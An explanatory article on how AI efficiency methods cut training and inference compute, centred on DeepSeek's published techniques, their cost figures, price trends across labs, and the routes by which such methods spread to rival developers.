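# How AI efficiency methods spread between labs, and whether cheaper inference speeds up AI research

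## What does it mean for an AI model to become cheaper to train or run?

AI efficiency methods let developers train or run a model with less computing. Computing is the largest expense for the companies that build the most capable models, and they use the same kinds of chips for research as for serving customers. A method that saves computing can therefore lower prices, free capacity for research, or both. Many developers keep such methods to themselves. Others publish them, especially DeepSeek, a Chinese company in Hangzhou owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention after it released its V3 model in December 2024 and said the computing used to train it had cost $5.6 million, according to Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*.

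A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. During training, the developer repeatedly runs huge quantities of text through the model and adjusts the parameters so that it better predicts what comes next. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Inference means running the trained model to generate text, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Models process text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Developers sell access by the token and usually charge more for the text the model writes than for the text a customer sends in.

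A developer pays to train a model once, but pays for inference every time someone uses it. Running inference for customers is called serving. Labs also run inference for themselves, for instance to generate the practice attempts in reinforcement learning. Whether cheaper inference speeds up AI research is a question about this internal use.

Compute means computing work or capacity, measured in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or money. To compare fleets of different chips, the research group Epoch AI, in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, so a chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the use of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the growth over the previous two years at roughly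 17-fold.

### The compute multiplier

The usual unit for an efficiency gain is the compute multiplier, the factor by which a method cuts the compute needed to reach a given result. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, explains it in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote the essay in January 2025 to defend American limits on chip sales to China, and he had some reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement. His example uses invented numbers. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. With a 2x multiplier, the 40% model would cost $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% model would cost $50 million instead of $100 million. Amodei thinks frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models, frequently find multipliers of about 1.2x,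 sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x.

Independent efficiency gains multiply, so four methods that each give a 1.2x gain together give slightly more than 2x. Methods that remove the same waste do not combine in this way. Some methods also give larger gains in larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point about the Transformer, the basic design of today's language models. A figure such as "2x" therefore applies to a particular scale and test, and is incomplete without them.

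In Amodei's example, a lab can use the efficiency gain to train the model that solves 40% for half the price, or it can spend the full $10 million on one that solves about 46%. The second choice can be described in terms of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. With a 2x multiplier, $10 million buys as much effective compute as $20 million would without it. Amodei says companies nearly always choose the better model.

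### Methods, utilisation and chips

To turn a training run into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that also shows where savings can arise:

cost = operations needed ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × share of the peak achieved) × price of a chip-hour

Better methods, such as a new model design or cleaner training data, can achieve the same result with fewer operations, and over the years the savings become large. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Hernandez and Brown's finding that researchers in 2019 could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 97.7% less compute.

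A model becomes cheaper to train or run when its chips achieve a larger share of their peak speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Denain and Wu assume that the main stage of training gets only 15% to 35% of what the hardware could do in theory. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on Nvidia H800s at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $3.7 million at 15% and $1.6 million at 35%, and would produce the same model. Inference tends to use even less of a chip's capacity than training does, which leaves more room for this kind of saving.

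Better chips raise the maximum number of operations that a dollar of chip rental buys. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) stresses that these gains multiply with the gains from better methods. If a method halves the operations needed and a new chip performs twice as many per dollar, the cost falls to a quarter. Counting operations can understate how much new hardware improves inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

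Scarcity also affects the price of a chip-hour, independently of efficiency. The ratio of Anthropic's revenue to its compute spending fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. According to the investor-research site Sacra, the company attributed the decline mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute at higher rates, so the ratio could have fallen without its methods becoming less efficient.

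### Price and cost

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, it charged $3.48 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25. A price is a cost plus a margin, and both the margin and the demand behind it vary a good deal, so the gap in list prices doesn't show that DeepSeek runs its models on a seventh or a ninth of the compute its competitors use.

DeepSeek's own prices are the clearest evidence that prices can change for reasons other than efficiency. Soon after launch, the company cut V4-Pro's price by 75%, to $0.87, first as a promotion and then permanently, as The Next Web's *DeepSeek made its 75% discount permanent* reported. In August, Fortune (2026) reported new peak-hour rates more than four times the old ones. The smaller V4-Flash went from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours and half of that off-peak. Some of the spring cut may reflect real savings, since DeepSeek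 had told customers to expect lower prices once Huawei made more of its new chips, but worsening efficiency can't explain a fourfold increase over one summer. OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% one day before a DeepSeek release, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, and the timing suggests rivalry at least as much as engineering.

Anthropic's accounts suggest how large a margin can be. In 2025 the company spent about $2.7 billion on inference to earn $4.5 billion, by Epoch AI's reading of press reports, or 60 cents per dollar of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports from the company's share-sale prospectus that revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute cost $8.9 billion in the same period, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) cites an estimate that less than a third of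 that went to serving customers, which is less than 20 cents per dollar of revenue. At that average rate, the compute behind a million output tokens, listed at $25, would cost under $5, not far above what DeepSeek was charging. This calculation is rough because Anthropic sells several models, as well as subscriptions and input tokens, but margin alone could account for most of the price gap.

Demand had the same effect. Gordon notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised prices and rationed use because they could not keep up with orders. The three companies' products also differed. DeepSeek's technical report placed V4 about three to six months behind the best American models. A token is also a poor unit of work, because one model may write several times as many tokens as another to solve the same problem.

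### How fast the price of a given ability falls

A fairer measure is the lowest price each year of getting a fixed result. The most quoted figures come from Epoch AI, which took score levels on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and tracked the token price of models that reached them. The data cover April 2023 to March 2025. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the score levels, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The steepest falls were also the most recent, so Epoch AI doubted that they would last.

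Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found much lower numbers in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied each model's token price by the number of tokens it used to get the cost of completing the whole test, which includes the long chains of reasoning that newer models produce. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and leave out the very early market. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, they repeated the analysis on open-weight models alone. Anyone can download and run these, so sellers can't add much markup. Then they removed the effect of cheaper chips, which they assumed to be 30% a year. The table shows the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score, for models that were the best value at the time.

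| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, net of cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3x | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7x | too few models | too few models |

The last column is the closest available measure of a yearly compute multiplier for inference, and about 3x is a good working figure, though an uncertain one. The 90% interval for the science questions runs from 1.5x to 6.8x, and the software result is compatible with no decline. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those that were good value, the progress on science questions disappeared after accounting for cheaper chips. The rate also depends on the level of performance. The cost of reaching the highest band of science scores fell 31-fold a year, compared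 with 1.7-fold for the lowest.

A newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still uses the 3.2x figure and adds a reason why raw prices fall so much faster. A developer can make inference cheaper by spending more on training, either by training a small model for far longer than usual or by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. The paper cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. Part of the fall in prices therefore comes from developers shifting spending from inference to training.

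Prices per token within a market tier fall even more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which means they fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. These figures do not hold ability fixed, and an economy model from 2026 can do far more than one from 2023.

Meanwhile, the best available model keeps getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a record score rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because each new record took a bigger model or longer reasoning. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next record needs a hundred times as much inference, the total cost rises tenfold. Inference is becoming very cheap for labs that want to run large volumes of work that older models could already do, but it may not be for labs that want the newest model.

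### Where a lab's compute goes

How much a lab gains from a saving depends on how it uses its compute, and company filings and press reports now allow some estimates of this. The figures below are Epoch AI's, and the percentages are calculated from them. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company and period | Research and development | Serving | R&D share |
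|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025, after putting a larger share into research in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's research share seems to have grown since then, to more than two thirds in the first half of 2026, if the estimate that Downing reports is right.

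Most research compute goes to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for released models made up 9.6% of research spending for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, though the MiniMax figure depends on a rough guess about one video model. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is likewise the cost of one final run. Amodei cites reports that the company had about 50,000 Nvidia chips at the time, worth on the order of $1 billion.

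These accounts don't show that "research and development" includes a great deal of inference. Reinforcement learning, data generation and the work of AI agents that write a lab's code all consist largely of running models. A method that halves the cost of inference therefore saves money on research as well as on serving users.

Two separate claims about such savings are common. The first is that efficiency methods spread quickly between labs. Amodei predicted that American and Chinese developers would soon apply whatever DeepSeek had found and they had not. If he is right, a published multiplier gives its inventor only a short advantage. The second is that cheaper inference speeds up research inside the labs, because a lab can afford to run more copies of a capable model to help develop the next one. *Keeping up with the GPTs* called that effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" in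 April 2026 and expected it to grow.

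## What did DeepSeek publish, and how does each method save compute?

DeepSeek has released technical reports, model weights (the trained parameters) and code from its own production systems. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers most of the methods the company is known for, some of which it had already tried in its V2 model earlier that year. DeepSeek followed with ways to process long texts using less compute in 2025 and 2026, and a full serving framework in October 2026. Some of the methods reduce the number of operations a model needs, and others reduce the time chips sit idle.

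### Multi-head latent attention

A language model is a stack of layers, and V3 has 61 of them. In each layer, a step called attention lets the current token draw on earlier ones. The layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the earlier tokens' keys to get a weight for each earlier token, then takes the weighted sum of their values. Each layer in V3 runs 128 copies of this process in parallel, called heads, each with different parameters.

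The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the chip stores them in memory, in the KV cache, and rereads them for each new token. Reading from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so a large cache slows down the writing of every token. It also takes up memory that could hold other users' conversations.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores a compressed version of the cache. For each token, the layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix of learned parameters to get a short list *c* of 512 numbers. Two more matrices can expand *c* into keys and values for all 128 heads:

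c = W<sub>down</sub> h, keys = W<sub>K</sub> c, values = W<sub>V</sub> c

The layer handles the token's position in the text separately, with an extra key of 64 numbers that all the heads share. The layer needs to store only *c* and this extra key.

Ordinary attention with 128 heads of width 128 would store 128 × 128 numbers per layer for each token's keys and as many for its values, or 32,768 in total. At 2 bytes per number and 61 layers, that is about 4 MB per token. MLA stores 576 numbers per layer (512 + 64), or about 70 KB per token, which is 57 times less. For a text of 128,000 tokens, MLA shrinks the cache from about 512 GB to 9 GB.

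The 57-fold figure somewhat overstates MLA's advantage, because many developers were already using grouped-query attention, which stores less by having several heads share the same keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later model, describes a version with eight shared sets of keys and values, each of width 128, as a common choice. That version stores 2,048 numbers per layer, about 3.6 times as many as MLA. DeepSeek says MLA performs about as well as full attention.

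MLA makes inference more efficient by shrinking the cache that the model builds up token by token. Training processes whole passages at once and doesn't build this cache, but DeepSeek also compresses the queries to save some memory during training.

### Mixture of experts

After attention, each layer passes the token through a feed-forward network, and these networks hold most of a model's parameters. A "dense" model uses all of these parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts (MoE), the layer instead has many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token.

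Every V3 layer after the first three has 256 experts to choose from, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The layer scores each of the 256 by how well the token's numbers match a list of numbers learned for that expert. It runs the eight highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Each token therefore uses 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%.

This saves compute in both training and inference, because the number of operations depends mainly on the active parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as many, but it would probably have been better than V3. A fair comparison would use a dense model of equal quality, which would be smaller,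 so the real compute multiplier is less than 18.

In an MoE model, the experts sit on different chips, so if too many tokens go to one expert, the other chips have to wait. Developers usually dealt with this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score when choosing the top eight. After every training step, the software lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty as a safeguard and found that the model performed better than with penalties alone.

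The method reduces operations but not memory, since all 671 billion parameters still have to be loaded. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that requests handled together use different experts, so at large batch sizes the chips may have to read nearly the whole model. An operator needs many more simultaneous users than for a dense model to spread those reads across enough requests. The smallest unit DeepSeek used to generate V3's answers had 320 chips in 40 servers. A company with little traffic could not keep a system like that busy and would benefit less from the method.

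### Eight-bit arithmetic

Developers commonly train language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format) for most of V3's large matrix multiplications. This halves the memory the numbers take up and, in theory, doubles the speed of those operations.

An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, which limits its precision, so the software has to scale each group of numbers to fit the available range. One unusually large number in a group then pushes many of the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek reduced this error by using small groups, with a separate scale for each run of 128 intermediate results and each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

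The H800 chip added a second source of error. When it sums a long series of 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, which led to errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the total into more precise 32-bit storage after every 128 elements. DeepSeek also kept attention, the choice of experts and a few other sensitive steps at higher precision.

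To test the scheme, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. Their training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of that of the 16-bit versions. DeepSeek also uses 8-bit arithmetic when serving models, so the method saves compute in both training and serving.

### Overlapping communication with computation

V3's experts are spread over many servers, so the chips have to keep sending tokens to one another. During training, this communication takes about as long as the computation. If the chips alternated between the two, their processors would be idle about half the time.

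For training, DeepSeek uses a scheduling method called DualPipe to reduce the time chips spend waiting for data. The software runs each batch of text forward through the layers, then works backward through them to calculate how to adjust the parameters. DualPipe pairs the forward work on one batch with the backward work on another and splits both into pieces, so the chip can compute a piece of one batch while the network carries data for the other. It also feeds batches in from both ends of the chain of chips, which cuts idle time further. In exchange, the chips have to hold two copies of the parameters, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 for communication.

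DeepSeek's DeepEP library transfers the data in both training and inference. When V3 reads prompts, the serving system similarly alternates between two small batches, computing on one while it moves data for the other. These methods let the developer use more of the chips' peak speed, but they don't reduce the number of operations.

### Predicting more than one token

During training, V3 predicts the next token and, through a small extra module, the token after that. DeepSeek introduced this multi-token prediction mainly to get a better model from the same data, because each position in the text then provides two training signals.

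The module can also speed up inference through speculative decoding. The module predicts a token ahead, and the main model checks that prediction while producing its own next token. If the prediction is right, the system gets two tokens while reading the parameters from memory roughly once. A wrong prediction wastes some arithmetic, so the technique helps most when the chips have spare computing capacity.

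DeepSeek replaced the module with DSpark in V4.1 Flash, its September 2026 model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DSpark drafts five tokens at once and estimates how likely each is to be right. The serving software uses these estimates and the current system load to decide how many of the drafted tokens to check. DeepSeek uses DSpark to speed up both its reinforcement learning and its service for customers.

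### Reinforcement learning without a critic

Reinforcement learning needs a baseline for judging the model's attempts, or rollouts, because a correct answer to an easy question should count for less than one to a hard question. The usual method, proximal policy optimisation, gets the baseline from a second model called a critic, which learns to predict how well an attempt will go. The critic is typically as large as the main model, and the developer has to train it and keep it in memory too.

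Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced a method without a critic in 2024, in their work on mathematical reasoning. It is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the average score of the group serves as the baseline. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the calculation for answer *i* as:

advantage<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub> − mean(R<sub>1</sub>, …, R<sub>G</sub>)

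where R is an answer's score and G the number of answers in the group. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and two are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes every token in the correct answers a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less so, with a limit on how far the model can move in one step. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing through its scores.

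GRPO saves compute in training, but it needs a group of rollouts for each question, so the compute it uses depends heavily on how efficient inference is. Inference efficiency has become more important as DeepSeek has done more reinforcement learning. V3's post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took about 0.2% as many chip-hours as its main training stage. For V3.2, a year later, the company put its post-training budget at more than 10% of the cost of the main stage.

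### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's famous cost figure comes from a short table in the V3 report. It multiplies chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the maximum text length to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
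| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The main stage of V3's training ran on 2,048 chips for a little under two months. Its cost is plausible for a model of this size. The stage took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at about $1.6 million per 10<sup>24</sup>, which matches Denain and Wu's formula for chips running at 35% of their peak. They assume 35% as the top of their range, so V3's training was efficient but not beyond what other developers could do. MoE accounts for much of the low total cost.

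DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Those experiments include the trillion-token runs that tested 8-bit arithmetic. V3 also learned from the outputs of one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the table doesn't include the cost of training that model. It also omits salaries and the price of buying chips rather than renting them. The total is therefore a poor guide to what another company would have to spend to develop V3 from scratch.

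### Open Source Week

In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek released a piece of its production software every day. The table is based on *open infra index* (2025), DeepSeek's page for the releases.

| Day | Release | What it does | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FlashMLA | Runs MLA quickly on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800 | Inference |
| 2 | DeepEP | Moves tokens between chips that hold different experts | Both |
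| 3 | DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers | Both |
| 4 | DualPipe | Overlaps computation with communication | Training |
| 4 | EPLB | Spreads busy experts more evenly over the chips | Mainly inference |
| 5 | 3FS and Smallpond | Store and prepare data, and keep old KV caches on disk for reuse | Both |

On the fourth day DeepSeek also published measurements of how well computation and communication overlapped in its systems. Several of the tools are small. The core of DeepGEMM is about 300 lines of code, and DeepSeek says it beats expert-tuned alternatives for most matrix sizes, reaching 1,350 trillion operations per second. FlashMLA reads the cache at up to 3,000 GB per second on an H800. The file system, 3FS, is much larger, and DeepSeek measured it at 6.6 TiB per second on a cluster of 180 machines.

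These releases made the V3 report's methods easier to implement. An engineer who reads about 8-bit training in the report still has to write fast code for it, which can involve details such as working around the H800's rounding problem. DeepGEMM contains code that does this.

### DeepSeek's account of its own service

DeepSeek ended the week with an extra release on 1 March, which described the system that served V3 and R1. It included figures for the 24 hours from noon on 27 February to noon on 28 February, Beijing time.

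In that period the two models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. The system took 56.3% of the input tokens from a cache on disk, because many requests begin with text it has already processed. It used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $87,072 a day.

DeepSeek reported that one server processed an average of 73,700 input tokens per second when reading prompts, including cached tokens, or 14,800 output tokens per second when writing answers. At those speeds, the day's input would have kept about 95 servers busy all day and the output about 131. Together, that is almost exactly the number of servers DeepSeek reported.

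The best-known number in the account is a "cost profit margin" of 545%. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists the R1 prices used to calculate it: $0.14 per million cached input tokens, $0.55 per million other input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. If DeepSeek had charged those prices for every token, its revenue that day would have been $562,027. Its profit would have been $474,955, or 545% of its costs. Companies more often state margin as a share of revenue, which would be 85% here.

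Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* reported that DeepSeek described its actual revenue as "substantially lower" than that. DeepSeek charged less for V3 than for R1, offered free use through its website and app, and gave discounts at night. The cost figure covers only the rental value of the chips serving users.

DeepSeek's cost is more informative than its margin. A million output tokens cost DeepSeek about 52 cents, with all costs, including reading the prompts, assigned to the output. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports similar performance by an outside team using public code. Its run on 96 H100 chips generated 22,300 output tokens per second per server, at 20 cents per million. The test used H100s instead of H800s and prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's users had on average about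 5,000 tokens in the cache for each token generated. Despite these differences, the result makes DeepSeek's figures credible.

The account also shows how savings on serving can reach research. DeepSeek used all the servers to answer users during the day. At night, when demand fell, it moved some of them to research and training, The Decoder reported. On a system like this, researchers can directly use chips that the service no longer needs.

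### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

MLA makes each cache entry smaller, but the model still has to read every entry each time it writes a token, so the total work of attention grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), introduced in V3.2-Exp in September 2025, lets the model read only the entries likely to matter.

A small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token *s* a score for its relevance to the current token *t*:

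I<sub>t,s</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>t,j</sub> · ReLU(q<sub>t,j</sub> · k<sub>s</sub>)

The indexer has a few heads of its own, numbered *j*. Each head compares a short query q from the current token with a short key k from the earlier token. ReLU sets negative matches to zero, and the weights w, which depend on the current token, set how much each head counts. The model then applies normal attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one token in 62.

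The main attention step's work now grows with L × 2,048. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with L², but it needs little compute because it has few heads and can run in 8-bit arithmetic. DSA therefore saves a lot of compute on long texts but little on short ones. It does not shrink the KV cache, since any entry might be needed for a later token.

DeepSeek added DSA to a model it had already trained. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained on 2.1 billion tokens to reproduce the pattern of full attention. Then it switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, about 6% as many as in V3's main training stage. This one-off training took considerable compute, but the resulting model needs less compute for inference.

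V3.2-Exp did about as well as its predecessor. In November 2025, the two had close ratings from user votes on ChatbotArena, and V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on one independent test of long texts. DeepSeek also used DSA during post-training, so the method saves compute on long rollouts as well as on serving.

### V4 and V4.1 Flash

The V4 models of 2026 can process texts of a million tokens. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both models alternate between two kinds of attention. Compressed Sparse Attention merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then uses DSA to choose which merged entries to read. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports fourfold compression for this step. Heavily Compressed Attention merges far more tokens into each entry and reads all the merged entries. Both kinds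 of attention keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed.

DeepSeek estimates that, at a length of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs. V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. The savings are smaller at the shorter lengths of ordinary conversations.

V4 also saves compute in ways that don't depend on context length. A single program called MegaMoE combines the communication and computation of an MoE layer. DeepSeek measured speed-ups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for general inference, and up to 1.96 times for work such as rollouts, where batches are often small. For training, DeepSeek switched most of the model to Muon, a parameter-adjusting algorithm that Jordan and colleagues had published in 2024. It chose Muon because the model learned faster and more stably with it.

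DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026 and built it for AI agents, which read much more text than they write. Normally each prompt token has to pass through all of a model's layers to fill the cache. In V4.1 Flash, which has 40 layers, the upper 20 take their long-range cache entries from the output of layer 20, so most prompt tokens can stop halfway. This nearly halves the work of reading a prompt. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. DeepSeek credits YOCO, a 2024 design by Sun and colleagues, as the inspiration.

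Several layers of V4.1 Flash also share the same cache entries, most of which are stored as 4-bit numbers. Its long-range cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash uses and 1/79 of V3's 70,272 bytes. For a million tokens, that comes to less than 1 GB, compared with about 70 GB at V3's rate, not counting a fixed amount that V4.1 Flash needs for recent tokens. Generating each token takes only a quarter more operations in a text of a million tokens than in one of 4,000.

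The gains since V3 are therefore mainly in inference on long texts, which is most of what agents and reasoning models do. MoE and 8-bit arithmetic still matter more for short questions.

### Serving code for Huawei chips

For a year and a half after Open Source Week, outsiders had only some important parts of DeepSeek's serving system. On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the framework it runs its own service on, with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported that DeepInfer supported one version of V4.1 Flash at first and that DeepSeek planned to add code for future models.

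On 1 December DeepSeek also published its production code for running V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the system was already handling substantial live traffic on Ascend 950 hardware. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. The median time to the first output token was 277 milliseconds, and each request then received about 138 tokens per second, compared with 20 to 22 for V3 and R1 in February 2025.

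According to further company figures reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), each chip read 26,030 new input tokens per second at full load, or 929,600 including cached tokens. The second figure is about 36 times higher because 97.2% of the input was already in the cache. An agent resends its whole history with every step, so nearly all of each request is old text. Comparing serving systems by input speed therefore requires knowing what share of the input was cached.

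DeepSeek estimated its revenue at about 118 yuan per chip-hour at off-peak prices. It did not give a cost for the Ascend chips with that figure, so the new system has no margin figure comparable to the 545%. The speeds show that DeepSeek's methods also work on non-Nvidia hardware.

### What came as papers, weights and code

DeepSeek published weights for V3, V3.2, both V4 models and V4.1 Flash. The methods themselves came out in different forms and at different times.

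| Method | Described in | Code from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| MLA | V2 report, 2024 | FlashMLA, February 2025 |
| MoE with many small experts | DeepSeekMoE paper, 2024 | DeepEP and EPLB, February 2025; MegaMoE, 2026 |
| 8-bit training | V3 report, December 2024 | DeepGEMM, February 2025 |
| DualPipe | V3 report, December 2024 | DualPipe, February 2025 |
| GRPO | Shao and colleagues, 2024 | Formula only |
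| DSA | V3.2 reports, 2025 | Inference code alongside the weights |
| V4's compressed attention | V4 report, 2026 | Inference code alongside the weights |
| V4.1 Flash's shared cache | V4.1 Flash report, September 2026 | DeepInfer, October 2026 |

DeepSeek's published code is more complete for inference than for training. The company trained V3 with an in-house framework called HAI-LLM. It released components such as DualPipe during Open Source Week, but not the framework. It tested the MegaMoE approach on Nvidia and Huawei chips, but the version it released with V4 was for Nvidia chips only.

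The largest omission is the training data. The V3 report describes 14.8 trillion "high-quality and diverse" tokens, with more mathematics, code and languages than V2 had, but it names no sources. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, R1 is not open-source AI, although many of DeepSeek's tools are open source.

The missing data matters more for the recent models. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1 Flash was about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and coding, though it has a third of the parameters. The company attributes this partly to better training data. It also says that V4.1 Flash's post-training uses no new algorithm and that all the important changes were in the data pipeline. A rival that copied every published method would still have to build its own data pipeline.

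## By what routes does a method reach a rival lab?

A lab can learn a competitor's methods from papers, released code or downloadable weights, or by hiring people who know them. If the competitor publishes nothing, engineers can try to work out a method after seeing a product that depends on it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, passes on what the other model can do but not the technique that makes it cheap to run.

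| Route | What the copier gets | What the copier still has to supply | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The idea, the formulas, some test results | Working code, data, its own experiments | The author, before publication |
| Released code | A working implementation | Adaptation to its own chips and models | The author, before release |
| Weights | A finished model with its efficiency methods built in | Chips to run it; data and training software for a successor | The developer, before release |
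| Staff | Experience of what works and what fails | Code, data, infrastructure | Employers and courts, in part |
| Reconstruction | Knowledge that something is possible | Nearly everything else | Almost nobody, once the product is out |
| Distillation | Ability at chosen tasks | Prompts, filtering, reinforcement learning | The teacher model's owner, in part |

### Papers

Engineers can learn from a paper which idea worked, how to calculate it and roughly how much it saved. That is nearly all they need to reproduce a method as simple as GRPO, whose main step is one line of arithmetic, but they need much more for 8-bit training because it requires code written for a particular chip.

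A lab that copies a method has to run its own tests, because authors seldom describe the ideas that failed, and a method that helped one model at one size may not help another. MiniMax and Z.ai can read everything DeepSeek publishes, but Epoch AI points out that they use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Authors can delay or withhold a paper, but once they publish it, any lab can read it. The big American labs follow the academic literature, and DeepSeek took the Muon algorithm and the idea behind V4.1 Flash's shared cache from other people's papers.

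### Shared code

Many companies serve their models with the same free software. The best-known programs are vLLM and SGLang, and Nvidia releases libraries for its own chips, such as TensorRT-LLM. When a programmer adds a method to one of these, every company that uses that software can get the method by installing an update. The programmer doesn't have to work for the lab that invented the method.

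How much the update helps depends on the method. Tools that move data between chips, such as DeepSeek's DeepEP, can speed up mixture-of-experts models from other developers. MLA and DSA, however, are parts of the model itself. Serving software that supports DSA will run DeepSeek's V3.2 efficiently, but a lab that wants DSA in its own model has to train the model to use it, which is expensive.

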